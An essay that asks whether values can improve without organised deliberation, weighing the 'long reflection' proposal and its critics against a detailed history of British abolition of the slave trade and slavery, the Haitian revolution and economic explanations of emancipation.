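# Moral change without a convened deliberation: abolition, women's suffrage and same-sex marriage

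## The question: can values improve without anyone organising it?

For most of recorded history, slavery was legal in much of the world, women could not vote even where men could, and no state married same-sex couples. Most respectable people defended these practices. Even Aristotle, who took ethics as seriously as anyone, thought that some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. Opinion has since changed. No government now defends slavery in public, women can vote almost everywhere that men can, and same-sex couples can marry in several dozen countries, though not in most. Campaigners, soldiers, judges, voters and legislators all contributed to these changes. But people hardly ever set up a body to work out whether the old practice was right and then acted on its answer.

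If a society's values can improve without anyone organising the improvement, there is less need to build institutions for that purpose. But if slavery, male-only voting and the ban on same-sex marriage ended largely by luck, it is risky to rely on values improving unaided. The question particularly interests philosophers who write about the very distant future, because some of them have proposed organising moral inquiry on a vast scale.

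### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill are the best-known advocates of the long reflection, the proposal that humanity, once safe from catastrophe, should take a long time to settle what is of value before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to other stars. In *The Precipice* (2020), which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes at length, Ord describes three phases in which humanity first reaches "existential security", then reflects, then achieves its potential. Existential security requires the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin to stay low when summed over the whole future. Ord calculates that at a constant risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century (1 per cent, then 0.9, then 0.81), the chance of never meeting such a catastrophe would be a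 little over 90 per cent.

MacAskill described the idea of a long reflection in a 2018 interview, which *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints with other early statements. He imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, with extinction risk near zero and far more intelligence and empirical knowledge than anyone has now. He compared this to a person thinking for a while before choosing a career, since tens of thousands of years are like a few minutes' thought for a civilisation that may last billions. He wanted the delay because people today probably believe abominable things with great confidence, as Aristotle and others did in the past. In a second interview, he suggested that AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while humans judged right and wrong, at least at first. He thought it would be reckless to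 simply tell such systems to find out what is right and then do it.

Much of this is still unspecified. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Long reflection*, lists proposed lengths from "centuries (or more)" to millions of years, and MacAskill said in 2018 that the structure of the long reflection needed a lot more work. In *Viatopia* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he presents it as one of several candidates for "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

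MacAskill worries about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every domain. This would be a strong form of transformative AI, or AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thinks the change will be too fast and too large for people to "just muddle through". He sees much to like in Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", which means fixing the most urgent problem and then the next, but he expects many huge problems to arrive at once, and somebody will have to rank them.

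One model MacAskill offers is the US Constitutional Convention. According to Wiblin's (2026) summary in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, its appeal is that the delegates locked in a deliberative process, with room for experiment, rather than a particular outcome. The model is awkward for anyone thinking about slavery, because the constitution the delegates wrote in 1787 barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808.

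Others doubt that anyone would ever convene a long reflection. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that some of the preparations would raise questions the reflection ought to consider first. To end the danger of nuclear war, humanity might need a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on the weapons, and whether to create one is such a question. So is whether to enhance human intelligence, which MacAskill thought might happen beforehand. Stocker also expects that some group would refuse to wait. If the first group to explore the galaxy stands to gain enormously, every group has a reason to go early, and knowing that the others have the same reason makes waiting look even worse. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone back. He grants that a fast enough computer might finish the inquiry in days, leaving little time for anyone to cheat,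 but building that computer would raise the same questions.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), also concludes that a long reflection would require world government. He argues, in a passage excerpted in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that many small choices move together and within a few decades add up to changes that a society could reverse only with enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and if a small group could veto its end, it might never end. One participant in the thread answered that a reflection could forbid only truly irreversible changes and permit those that are merely very hard to reverse. The reply was that, with enough effort, almost anything short of extinction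 is reversible, so such a rule would forbid very little.

The history of abolition is relevant to an exchange in the same thread. One participant saw no real alternative to ordinary life and said that humanity, if it survives, "is going to bumble along as it always has". In this participant's view, concerned people do better to build a movement whose worries slowly become mainstream. Another replied that bumbling along is not the default, because without some deliberate effort humanity will die out or end in one of several dystopias.

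MacAskill himself has praised slow moral change through movements. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he calls Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who opposed slavery on his own initiative, a "moral entrepreneur" and says his contemporaries thought him a weirdo. He writes that moral progress needs heretics who can endure ridicule. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) reproduces the passage.

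### Convened deliberation and undirected change

A convened deliberation is a process that people set up to work out what is right or what to do, with chosen members, a question and time to consider it. Undirected change is change in a society's values that no person or body steers as a whole, though many people within it act on purpose. A convened deliberation can take place within an undirected change, because it is a procedure rather than the course of an entire society.

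A parliament debating a bill is the hardest case to classify. It has chosen members, a question and sometimes enough time, but it is a standing body that nobody set up for that question. Its members have parties, constituents and often investments to consider, and they are deciding what the law will be. They can outlaw a practice that most of them find tolerable, or leave legal one that they find wicked. An ordinary vote on a bill is therefore not a convened deliberation, but a commission is one if parliament appoints it to consider whether a practice is right and its members are free to reach either conclusion.

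Judges address the even narrower question of what existing law requires for the parties in front of them, and they have to wait for somebody to bring a case. In 1872 officials in St Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter, and she took her claim to the Supreme Court. Kellogg (2022) recounts in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* that the nine men on the Court declined to read the Fourteenth Amendment in her favour. They had no mandate to decide whether women *ought* to vote.

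A Quaker meeting held to decide whether members may own slaves counts as a convened deliberation for Quakers, as long as the answer is still open when the meeting begins. Its decision binds nobody else. If the rest of the country reaches the same view decades later, that larger change is still undirected, even if the Quakers started it.

A campaign committee choosing between a petition and a boycott also has members and an agenda, but it has already decided what is right. In the definition, "what to do" means what the society should do about the practice, not the tactics by which one side can win. An undirected change can therefore involve many meetings and careful plans. It remains undirected unless some body guides the society's change of mind as a whole.

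### Change and improvement

Moral change is a shift in what a society approves of. Moral progress is a shift that is also an improvement, so identifying it requires a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes several competing standards. Michael Huemer, a moral realist (someone who thinks there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes), points to the recent and coherent decline of slavery, torture, war and colonialism, and argues that the best explanation is that liberal values are true. Dale Jamieson starts from cases that any plausible index of progress must count, such as the abolition of slavery. Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist, defines progress as "progress from" rather than "progress to". In his view, people make progress when they get out of a situation that some of them resent, through a change that everyone affected would endorse in a fully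 informed and sympathetic conversation.

A simpler version of Kitcher's standard is enough for slavery, the vote and marriage. A change is an improvement if it ends a serious harm or exclusion that the people subjected to it objected to, and that its defenders could justify only by discounting those people. One can accept this standard whether or not one believes in moral facts, and without any picture of the ideal society.

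A sceptic may still reject this, because giving every person's complaint some weight is already a liberal idea, one that a convinced defender of hierarchy never granted. Jamieson concedes that his own list may carry the bias of the liberal culture he lives in. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill go further in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They argue that the processes that produced modern Western values also produced the people now judging them, so it is not surprising that those people prefer the present. Had Germany won the Second World War, or the Soviet Union the Cold War, prevailing values might be far more authoritarian, and the people holding them would presumably be just as pleased with how things had gone.

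Moorhouse and MacAskill add that how much values have improved depends on the moral theory used to judge them. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing in the world as possible, might count the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people.

More detail about abolition won't answer this sceptic, who objects to the standard for judging progress. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who rejects every standard cannot even say that ending chattel slavery made things better. The weaker form of the worry is harder to dismiss. Slavery, the vote and marriage come to mind as examples of progress *because* most people who discuss them approve of how they turned out, and any list chosen that way will look encouraging.

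### Two readings of the same history

On the hopeful reading, values can improve without anyone convening a deliberation. *The Long Reflection* (Ord, 2020) describes a clear decline in persecution and intolerance over the centuries, and a marked rise in personal freedom and political equality, all with nobody in charge. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson draws on British abolitionism and the American civil rights movement to explain how such change happens. She argues that unaccountable power blinds people to the wrongs they do and that better arguments rarely correct this, but that protest unsettles old norms until people start to reflect instead of making excuses. If she is right, a free society with vocal minorities is already conducting a moral inquiry of sorts. A reviewer in Prospect wants something like this for the future, in a society that prizes moral exploration and lets opinions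 compete. Ord himself does not draw the hopeful conclusion. He thinks even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, and he still wants the long reflection.

Kitcher draws the opposite lesson from nearly the same cases (his are abolition, wider opportunities for women and growing tolerance of same-sex relationships). In Kellogg's account, he regards past progress as needlessly slow and unsteady, and thinks a method of inclusive conversation could have made it faster and more thorough. On this reading, people mostly waited generations for a hearing, while war and accident settled questions that argument should have settled. Kitcher counts the failure to invite the suffragists into conversation as a correctable error. A commentator in his own book objects that much of moral progress was a history of power, which dominant groups wielded and the dominated eventually seized in part.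 That objection weakens Kitcher's case for inclusive conversation more than his complaint about the past. If change had to wait until the oppressed could seize some power, it came too late for everyone who died first, and it may never come for those who cannot organise.

Which reading fits better depends on four details, which may differ from case to case. The first is what moved people, since a change that came from argument is better evidence of a tendency towards improvement than a by-product of a war or a party's search for votes. The second is who was excluded from the decision, because a process that shuts out the people with the most at stake has to reach the right answer without hearing them. The third is how long the change took. The Nineteenth Amendment gave American women the vote in August 1920, 48 years after Virginia Minor's registration was rejected, and she did not live to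 see it. The fourth is how close the change came to failing. A reform that narrowly succeeded once, in one place, is poor evidence of a dependable tendency, while one that recovered from defeat and came about separately in several countries is much better evidence.

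## Britain bans the slave trade, 1787 to 1807

The case against slavery was about a century old before anyone in Britain organised to act on it. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slaveholding based on the Golden Rule. They saw no more right to enslave black people than white people, and they thought a man who bought stolen people was as bad as the man who stole them. Anthis and Anthis (2017) quote the protest at length in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*. By 1730 several Quaker groups had publicly opposed the transatlantic trade, but many Quakers still owned slaves, as they had since they first settled in the Americas.

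The historian Christopher Leslie Brown wrote *Moral Capital* (2006) to explain why a British movement against the slave trade formed in the late 1780s and not earlier. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the book, he says the Quakers could change from within because they had never developed a theological orthodoxy. They gave dissenters more room than other churches, whose hierarchies controlled what people could say. They were also uneasy about wealth and hostile to violence, and slavery produced great wealth by violent means. When purists began to call slaveholding un-Quaker, other Quakers listened, and giving up slaves became a test of being a proper Quaker. The purists at first cared mainly about what it meant to be a Quaker, and raised the matter with non-Quakers only later.

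Scholars differ on how much everyone else already objected to slavery and the slave trade. Morgan, in *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010), thinks most Europeans saw no moral difference between shipping Africans and shipping any other commodity. He cites the 1783 trial over the *Zong*, a ship whose crew had thrown 133 captives overboard so that the owners could claim the insurance. Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, said that in law it was as if they had thrown horses overboard. But the case is better evidence of what insurance law allowed than of what people felt, and Mansfield had ruled in 1772 for James Somerset, a fugitive whose owner wanted to ship him to Jamaica. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), believe that most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but they find no significant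 constituency for doing anything about it before the 1780s.

Brown agrees with them, and the point is central to his book. He says that it takes no great moral insight to see that slavery is wrong, and that people in many slaveholding societies saw it but also saw slavery as the way the world worked, and carried on with their lives. He compares this to eating meat, which he thinks many people know is cruel and unnecessary but do anyway.

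Eltis's *Abolition and Identity in the very Long Run* describes a sound argument against slavery that failed when it was made publicly in 1700. Samuel Sewall, a New England judge, pointed out that colonists who deplored the enslavement of New Englanders in North Africa were doing the same thing to Africans. He lost the exchange that followed, and slavery met little opposition in New England until the Revolution. In 1792 Charles James Fox made much the same point in the House of Commons, asking how members would feel if a Bristol ship carried off French aristocrats to sell in Jamaica. His argument was no better than Sewall's, but this time the trade's defenders replied only that it was profitable and that Africans were better off out of Africa.

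Eltis thinks the audience had changed, because Europeans had slowly begun to count Africans among the people they could not treat that way. Some of his evidence is the names of slave ships. Eighteenth-century owners sent out slavers called *Liberty*, and French owners sent out the *Fraternité* after their revolution, with no sign that they noticed anything odd. Such names had vanished by the trade's last years, from 1850 to 1867. This is weak evidence on its own, since most of the ships also worked in other trades, but it fits the different receptions Sewall and Fox got.

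### Why the movement formed when it did

A slow change in sympathy cannot explain why people organised when they did, in 1787. Brown points to the American Revolution. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for selling slaves, and the British blamed American planters for buying them. Little came of the quarrel at the time, but it ended what Brown calls a kind of conspiracy of silence. Slavery had benefited everyone in the empire except the slaves, so nobody powerful had a reason to raise the subject until the political elite split over America and each side wanted something to hold against the other. Brown claims only that the Revolution created the conditions for abolitionism, not that it caused it.

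According to Kaufmann and Pape, many Britons also took the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of God's anger, and in a pamphlet that year Quakers asked whether an iniquity as great as the slave trade could go unpunished. In 1807 the lawyer James Stephen was still telling readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the source of God's wrath.

Brown thinks a historian has to explain why particular people found it worthwhile to act, since people can live for generations with a practice they know is wrong. He finds that nearly all of them, with the exception of Anthony Benezet, a Quaker campaigner in America, had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important person in the English movement, was a young man who wanted to make a name for himself. The Quakers were defending what made them distinct. Kaufmann and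 Pape describe similarly mixed motives among Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England, who supplied most of the movement's energy and money. Dissenters had grievances against the Church and the aristocracy, and saw both as allies of the planters in one corrupt system. The Church owned two plantations on Barbados. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown says that ideals would never have been enough, because the change also had to look useful to very important people.

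Brown insists that none of this makes the abolitionists insincere. The moral argument also still mattered. Opposing the slave trade could bring credit to a Quaker, or later to a government, only because much of the public already thought the trade disgraceful. Brown now gives more weight than he did in the book to the ideas of the period, such as growing contempt for the old legal fiction that enslavement spared the lives of captives taken in just wars. Moral opinion was therefore probably necessary, but on its own it had achieved almost nothing for a century.

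Brown also says he made too little of the fact that the abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted. Most abolitionists expected them to keep working in much the same way once free, and nearly all believed in some form of racial inferiority. Some black people living in Britain made themselves heard anyway. Morgan notes that Olaudah Equiano brought the *Zong* case to the campaigner Granville Sharp, and that Ottobah Cugoano was probably the first to propose that the Royal Navy stop slave ships at sea, which it later did.

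### Petitions and sugar

The Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition against the trade in 1783. Four years later, abolitionists in London founded a committee to coordinate groups around the country. The committee campaigned against the trade but not against slavery itself, hoping that planters who could not buy new captives would have to improve their treatment of the people they already held, and that slavery would then decline. Quakers paid for much of the work, but the public leaders were respectable Anglicans. William Pitt, the prime minister, asked his friend William Wilberforce to speak for the campaign in Parliament, as UK Parliament's *Wilberforce makes the case* recounts.

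Clarkson collected evidence and toured the country with it. He travelled more than 35,000 miles, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. He carried a chest of ivory, pepper, cotton and other goods to show what Africa could sell instead of people. He also drew up a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people in the hold. Each had 16 inches of space, according to UK Parliament's *The first parliamentary debates*. The London committee sent a copy of the plan to every member of both Houses.

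The committee did not control the movement it had started. Drescher's *The Breakthrough 1787–92* shows that Manchester decided to petition Parliament in December 1787 although the committee thought it was too early. Even some Quakers on the committee worried about Clarkson's zeal. Fox was pleased to hear from Manchester because he had expected cotton manufacturers to be less liberal on the subject than they should be.

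In 1788 Parliament received 102 petitions against the trade. Kaufmann and Pape write that these probably had more than 60,000 signatures, while UK Parliament's *The history of petitions* gives a figure of over 100,000. The campaign of 1791 and 1792 produced 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, a number equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. The National Library of Scotland counts 185 of the 519 as Scottish. Contemporaries noticed that more people had signed than had voted for the Parliament they were petitioning.

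Stephen Fuller, the London agent for Jamaica, wrote in despair that petitions were coming in from everywhere although the signers had no grievance of their own. Some even expected abolition to hurt their business. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers told Parliament that they wanted the slave trade abolished even though they would probably sell less to Africa without it. Signing required little sacrifice, and organisers in Ipswich had to reassure the poor that it would cost them nothing. But the number of signatures still shows that a great many people with no stake in the trade, and no vote, wanted it to stop.

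Giving up sugar was a slightly greater sacrifice. From late 1791 campaigners asked households to stop buying West Indian produce, and women, who seldom signed the petitions, often led the effort. In Biggleswade supporters went door to door asking for pledges, and two travelling Quakers tried to count every abstainer in Cornwall. The West India merchants took the boycott seriously enough to form a committee against it. But they probably lost little money, because a slave revolt had just destroyed more than 200 plantations in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. Prices rose, and Britain sold large amounts of sugar to the rest of Europe.

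### Parliament takes its time

Britain also held official inquiries into the trade. A committee of the Privy Council, the monarch's advisers, took evidence in 1788 and reported in 1789, and the Commons then heard its own witnesses. These inquiries were the closest Britain came to a convened deliberation on the trade, and they gave abolitionists much testimony to publish. They also helped opponents of abolition, who could respectably delay a vote by asking for more evidence. In 1791, after three years of inquiry, the Commons rejected abolition by 163 votes to 88.

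Denmark set up a commission in the same year and got a better result, at least on paper. In March 1792 it became the first European slave-trading state to ban the trade, with effect from 1803. Ernst Schimmelmann, the minister behind the ban, sat on the commission and owned more slaves than anyone else in the Danish West Indies. Morgan thinks the most important reason for the decision was that the Danes expected Britain and France to abolish the trade soon and then press smaller countries to follow. The commission may therefore have reached the right answer largely by guessing what Britain and France would do.

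The petitions of 1792 got the Commons to act after the hearings had failed to. That spring it voted by a large majority to end the trade, but only gradually, by 1796. The revolt in Saint-Domingue probably helped, because abolitionists could blame it on the huge number of Africans whom the French had recently brought in. The House of Lords never agreed to the resolution, and it lapsed. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, was the politician most closely tied to the gradual plan. His defenders say that nothing faster could have passed, while Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, calls him a "great delayer".

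*Slavery British MPs in their own words* (African Business, 2011) quotes a speaker in the Commons in 1806 who recalled that even the man who wanted the longest delay had proposed abolition in 1800. Morgan cites a report that the West India planters and merchants would have accepted that date. Some 80,000 Africans a year crossed the Atlantic in this period, about half of them on British ships. On those figures, the eleven-year delay between the date the Commons had chosen and the eventual ban allowed British ships to carry more than 400,000 people into slavery.

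Most of the delay was due to France. Louis XVI's execution and the war that began in 1793 made British conservatives afraid of any reform. Although few abolitionists were republicans, republicans all supported abolition, and when the French abolished slavery in their colonies in 1794 the cause looked revolutionary. News of killing and ruin in Saint-Domingue turned more people against it. The government banned meetings of more than fifty people and arrested reformers, though it left alone the churches and chapels on which the movement depended. Wilberforce kept introducing bills, and Pitt voted for them but never made abolition government policy. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* records that one bill passed the Commons in 1804, by 69 votes to 36, but failed in the Lords. UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* counts the defeat of 1805 as the eleventh in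 15 years.

Meanwhile, so many white soldiers were dying of disease in the Caribbean that the army began buying Africans to serve as soldiers. This made the British government the largest single buyer of newly arrived captives.

Three things then changed. Napoleon restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so opposing it became patriotic again. Victory at Trafalgar in 1805 left Britain in command of the sea. Pitt died in January 1806, and a coalition under Lord Grenville took office, with Fox as its leading Whig (the Whigs were the more reform-minded of the two main parties). It was the first government to back abolition.

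Grenville's ministers started with a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies and the islands Britain had captured. They presented it as a war measure to avoid strengthening rivals, or islands that Britain might have to return when peace came. The bill also covered about three-quarters of the British slave trade. Wilberforce and his friends pretended to take little interest. According to UK Parliament's account, their opponents realised what the bill would do only at the third reading, while Kaufmann and Pape think no one was deceived. When a peer accused Grenville of introducing abolition under another name, he replied that he would be glad if it were true. The bill passed in May 1806.

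The full ban followed early in 1807. The Lords supported it by 100 votes to 34, and the Commons, after ten hours of debate, by 283 to 16. Few of the bill's opponents still claimed that the trade was right. Lord Redesdale, in Hansard's *HL Deb 10 February 1807 vol 8 cc701-3*, objected that Parliament could not safely end the trade without ending slavery too, and predicted revolution in the islands. The bill became law on 25 March 1807 and took effect that May. By then the king had brought down the coalition over concessions to Catholics, within weeks of the votes on the slave trade.

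Kaufmann and Pape explain the ban mostly by party politics. Only about thirty members of the Commons reliably voted against the trade out of religious conviction, and they could not bargain, because they would give up nothing on slavery and agreed on little else. Each party helped them anyway for its own reasons. Abolition was the most the Whigs could get from their reform programme. The more flexible Tories could use it to show that an unelected elite listened to the public, and it was a smaller concession than widening the vote. But without the petitions, neither party would have had much to gain.

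### Was the trade already dying?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, thought this story gave the abolitionists too much credit. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) he argued that American independence had sent the British Caribbean into permanent decline. The soil was exhausted, the planters were in debt and slave labour was inefficient. A protected market in Britain kept the plantations going and led them to grow more sugar than anyone could sell. Meanwhile, industrial Britain was moving towards free trade and had less and less need for them. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", he wrote. His view became so widespread in the Caribbean that, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books recalls, Air Jamaica's magazine once presented it to passengers as fact.

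If Williams was right, the ban is poor evidence that moral opinion can overcome a strong economic interest, because the interest was no longer strong. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher tested whether it had weakened, using the kind of trade statistics Williams had relied on. He found that British trade with the West Indies grew sharply between the early 1780s and the end of the century. Its share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long fall only well after the ban.

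Kaufmann and Pape, like Morgan, reject the theory of decline. They report that British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Both shares were rising. Britain had also just acquired Trinidad and the rich land of Demerara, on the South American coast, where planters wanted as many captives as they could get. These figures make the theory hard to defend in its original form.

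As the New York reviewer points out, Drescher does not explain why many people at the time believed that the West Indies were in decline. The older islands may have shaped that impression more than the booming new colonies did. A colony can also be profitable but badly run and deep in debt. Morgan credits David Beck Ryden with the best attempt to revive Williams's thesis.

Williams's main surviving contribution is his insistence that historians look for the interests involved. Some planters had reason to want the trade stopped. On Barbados the enslaved population was beginning to grow without imports, and one estate attorney said in 1801 that he would as soon advise throwing money into the sea as buying Africans. A ban would raise the value of the slaves such owners already had and hold back their competitors in Demerara. Parliament passed the 1806 bill as a measure of wartime strategy. Interests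 like these help explain when and how the ban passed, but they can't account for the 390,000 signatures. Industrial capitalism was connected with antislavery mainly in the later fight over slavery itself.

It is less clear that Britons knew how much they were giving up. Eltis says that most early abolitionists saw no conflict between humanity and profit. They expected free workers to produce more than slaves, and Africa to become a good customer once the slavers had gone. They were wrong about both, and the long effort to suppress other countries' slave trades cost far more than anyone had expected. But planters and merchants had warned loudly of losses throughout the campaign, and the public had heard them. In 1806 even Liverpool, the centre of the British slave trade, replaced an MP well known for defending the West India interest with one who favoured abolition.

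## Slavery itself is ended: revolt, Parliament and war

The 1807 ban on the slave trade freed nobody, and slavery did not die out as the London committee had hoped. Hurst Publishers' *Remembering Abolition* puts the number of Africans still enslaved on British-owned plantations in the 1830s at 665,000. By then the slaves of the French colony of Saint-Domingue had long since freed themselves.

### Haiti

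Saint-Domingue was France's richest colony and had nearly half a million slaves when the revolt began in August 1791. The revolutionaries in Paris had declared two years earlier that all men were free and equal, but they left slavery in place until war changed their minds. By 1793 Britain and Spain were both fighting France, both wanted the colony, and the Spanish were arming the rebels. Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, a commissioner whom Paris had sent to restore order, needed soldiers. He had disliked slavery before he crossed the Atlantic, but he declared the slaves of the northern province free only in August 1793, when he was close to losing the colony. The National Convention confirmed his decision in February 1794 and extended it to the other French colonies.

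That vote did not make freedom permanent. In 1802, during a short peace with Britain, Napoleon sent armies to the Caribbean to take back control. In Guadeloupe, where people had been free for eight years, the French won and enslaved them again. In Saint-Domingue, black officers who had gone over to the French changed sides when they heard about Guadeloupe. War and yellow fever then destroyed the French army, and the colony declared its independence as Haiti on 1 January 1804. The decree had promised freedom in both colonies, but people in Saint-Domingue kept it because they won the war, while those in Guadeloupe had to wait until France abolished slavery a second time in 1848.

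The Haitian victory did less for slaves elsewhere than their owners had feared. The British politician Henry Brougham recalled that people on the neighbouring islands thought a black state "must be fatal to all the other slave colonies", but planters in Cuba and Brazil took over the markets Haiti had left and bought more captives to supply them. Blackburn notes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that Haiti was in effect on Britain's side for the rest of the war with Napoleon. France did not recognise Haiti's independence until 1825, when French warships arrived to demand 150 million francs for the former owners in return.

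### Parliament frees the slaves and pays their owners

British campaigners turned to slavery itself in 1823, and for some years asked only for better treatment and gradual freedom. In the last days of 1831, tens of thousands of slaves in western Jamaica stopped work, and many set fire to the estates. Their leader, Samuel Sharpe, was a Baptist deacon who had planned a strike for wages. The rebels killed about fourteen white people. Soldiers and militia crushed the rising within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. White mobs blamed the missionaries and tore down Baptist and Methodist chapels.

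The revolt in Saint-Domingue had set British abolition back by years, but the Jamaican revolt brought it forward. Britain was no longer at war with a revolutionary France, so opposing slavery no longer looked disloyal. The mobs' attacks on chapels also strengthened opposition to slavery among Baptists and Methodists in Britain, who were already signing petitions and now heard about the attacks from returning missionaries. Because the rebels had been defeated, they could win only if people in London changed course, out of either sympathy or fear of another revolt. Hirsch, in *The myth of Britain’s ‘clean break’ with slavery*, calls the Act that followed a victory led by black campaigners. This usefully corrects the story that Parliament simply bestowed freedom, but the Jamaicans couldn't dictate terms as the Haitians had.

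The Reform Act of 1832 also changed Parliament, taking seats from small boroughs controlled by rich patrons and giving some of them to growing towns such as Manchester. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that at least 130 of the members who won seats in the next election had pledged to abolish slavery. In 1833 about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions for abolition.

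The Slavery Abolition Act passed that August and took effect a year later. It freed children under six outright. Everyone else became an "apprentice" who had to keep working for the former owner without wages. Field workers were to do this for up to 45 hours a week until 1840. After more campaigning, apprenticeship ended for everybody in 1838. The government paid the owners £20 million, about 5 per cent of Britain's GDP, and gave the freed people nothing. It borrowed the money, and taxpayers finished repaying it in 2015.

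Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) defends this payment as the only practical and peaceful way to free more than 800,000 people. It may well have been the only way to pass the bill, since even in the reformed House of Commons 51 of 550 members had links to West Indian plantations. But the payment also shows the limits of the moral change, since many people who agreed that slavery was wrong still thought the owners had a claim worth honouring, and few thought the slaves were owed anything for a lifetime's work.

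Eric Williams's economic explanation is still popular. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), the historian James Walvin calls it the general consensus of this century, while Gelien Matthews stresses the revolutionary conduct of the enslaved. The economic case is stronger for 1833 than for 1807. Falling sugar prices had hurt the planters, and Kaufmann and Pape report that British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after the 1807 ban on the slave trade, while rival slave economies more than tripled theirs. Some of that fall came after emancipation. But much of the planters' trouble came from the ban, which stopped them from buying more enslaved people while their rivals still could. Parliament had therefore weakened the planters in 1807, which made them easier to defeat in 1833.

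### Industry and the vote against slavery

Figueroa and Fouka think economic growth mattered in another way, by giving power to people who already disliked slavery. They collected 12,124 petitions against the slave trade or slavery that Parliament received between 1788 and 1833, and matched them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. Nobody had recorded how industrial each parish was from year to year, so they estimated it in two ways. First, they multiplied the share of a parish that lay over coal by the country's coal consumption each year. Second, they multiplied the number of water mills a parish had in the fifteenth century by an index of national industrial output. They used old mills because places that had them tended to have both water power and people who could build machinery.

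They then compared each parish with itself over time, which rules out fixed differences between parishes as an explanation. As British industry grew, petitions rose by about 19 per cent more in parishes with the most coal than in parishes with none. The gap was 21 per cent between parishes with ten old mills and parishes with none. The industrial parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and for Catholic rights, but they sent no more petitions against abolition than other parishes did, so they weren't just petitioning about everything.

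Mills might only be a sign that a place was already rich. Figueroa and Fouka therefore predicted where mills would stand from the terrain alone, using the combination of flowing water and steep ground that can turn a wheel. This made the estimated effect more than ten times as large. They suggest several harmless explanations, including that medieval records measure water power poorly, but the increase is so large that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

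A petition from Manchester in 1806 gives some idea of who supported abolition. It survived because it went to the House of Lords, whereas a fire in 1834 destroyed most of those sent to the Commons. Local family historians have used trade directories to find occupations for 281 of its 2,348 signers. Forty-three were manufacturers and 42 were textile workers, though the town had far more workers than factory owners. The manufacturers also signed earlier, on about the third sheet on average, compared with the fifth for other signers with known occupations. They may have been more enthusiastic, since people had to walk to an inn, shop or church to sign, or organisers may have wanted important names at the top. However, the sheets may no longer be in their original order. Trade directories also cover employers better than mill hands, and the occupations of some 2,000 signers remain unknown.

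The evidence from Parliament is more direct. In the Commons that passed the 1833 Act, industrialists were 36 percentage points more likely than other members to vote with the antislavery side. The gap was still 27 points after Figueroa and Fouka allowed for party, religion, education, constituency and links to slavery. Only one of the 25 industrialists appears in the records of British slave ownership, compared with 30 per cent of members with merchant interests and 15 per cent of the gentry. But a lack of links to slavery was evidently not enough to make members support abolition, because only about 7 per cent of noblemen had such links and they were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than other members.

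To measure values, Figueroa and Fouka counted words in 7,798 parliamentary speeches. They call a speaker universalist if he uses more words about harm and fairness and fewer about loyalty and authority, on the theory that such a person cares about strangers nearly as much as about his own group. Industrialists scored higher than other members, even when the count excluded debates on slavery, and noblemen scored lower. But when Figueroa and Fouka compared speakers within the same debate, the industrialists' lead shrank by half and was no longer statistically significant. Industrialists also used the words "justice" and "injustice" unusually rarely.

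A simple model ties the findings together. Suppose that a group values abolition at *v* and would lose income *y* if it happened. Joining the campaign costs the group *c* and raises the chance of success by *p*. The group will join if

*p*(*v* − *y*) > *c*.

Quakers joined first because their *v* was high. Industrial growth then made manufacturers richer and more influential, which raised their *p*, and they had almost no *y* to lose. As more people joined, *c* fell for everybody else, and the rest of the middle class followed. In this model, the people who already think slavery is wrong become more powerful, and nobody else has to be persuaded.

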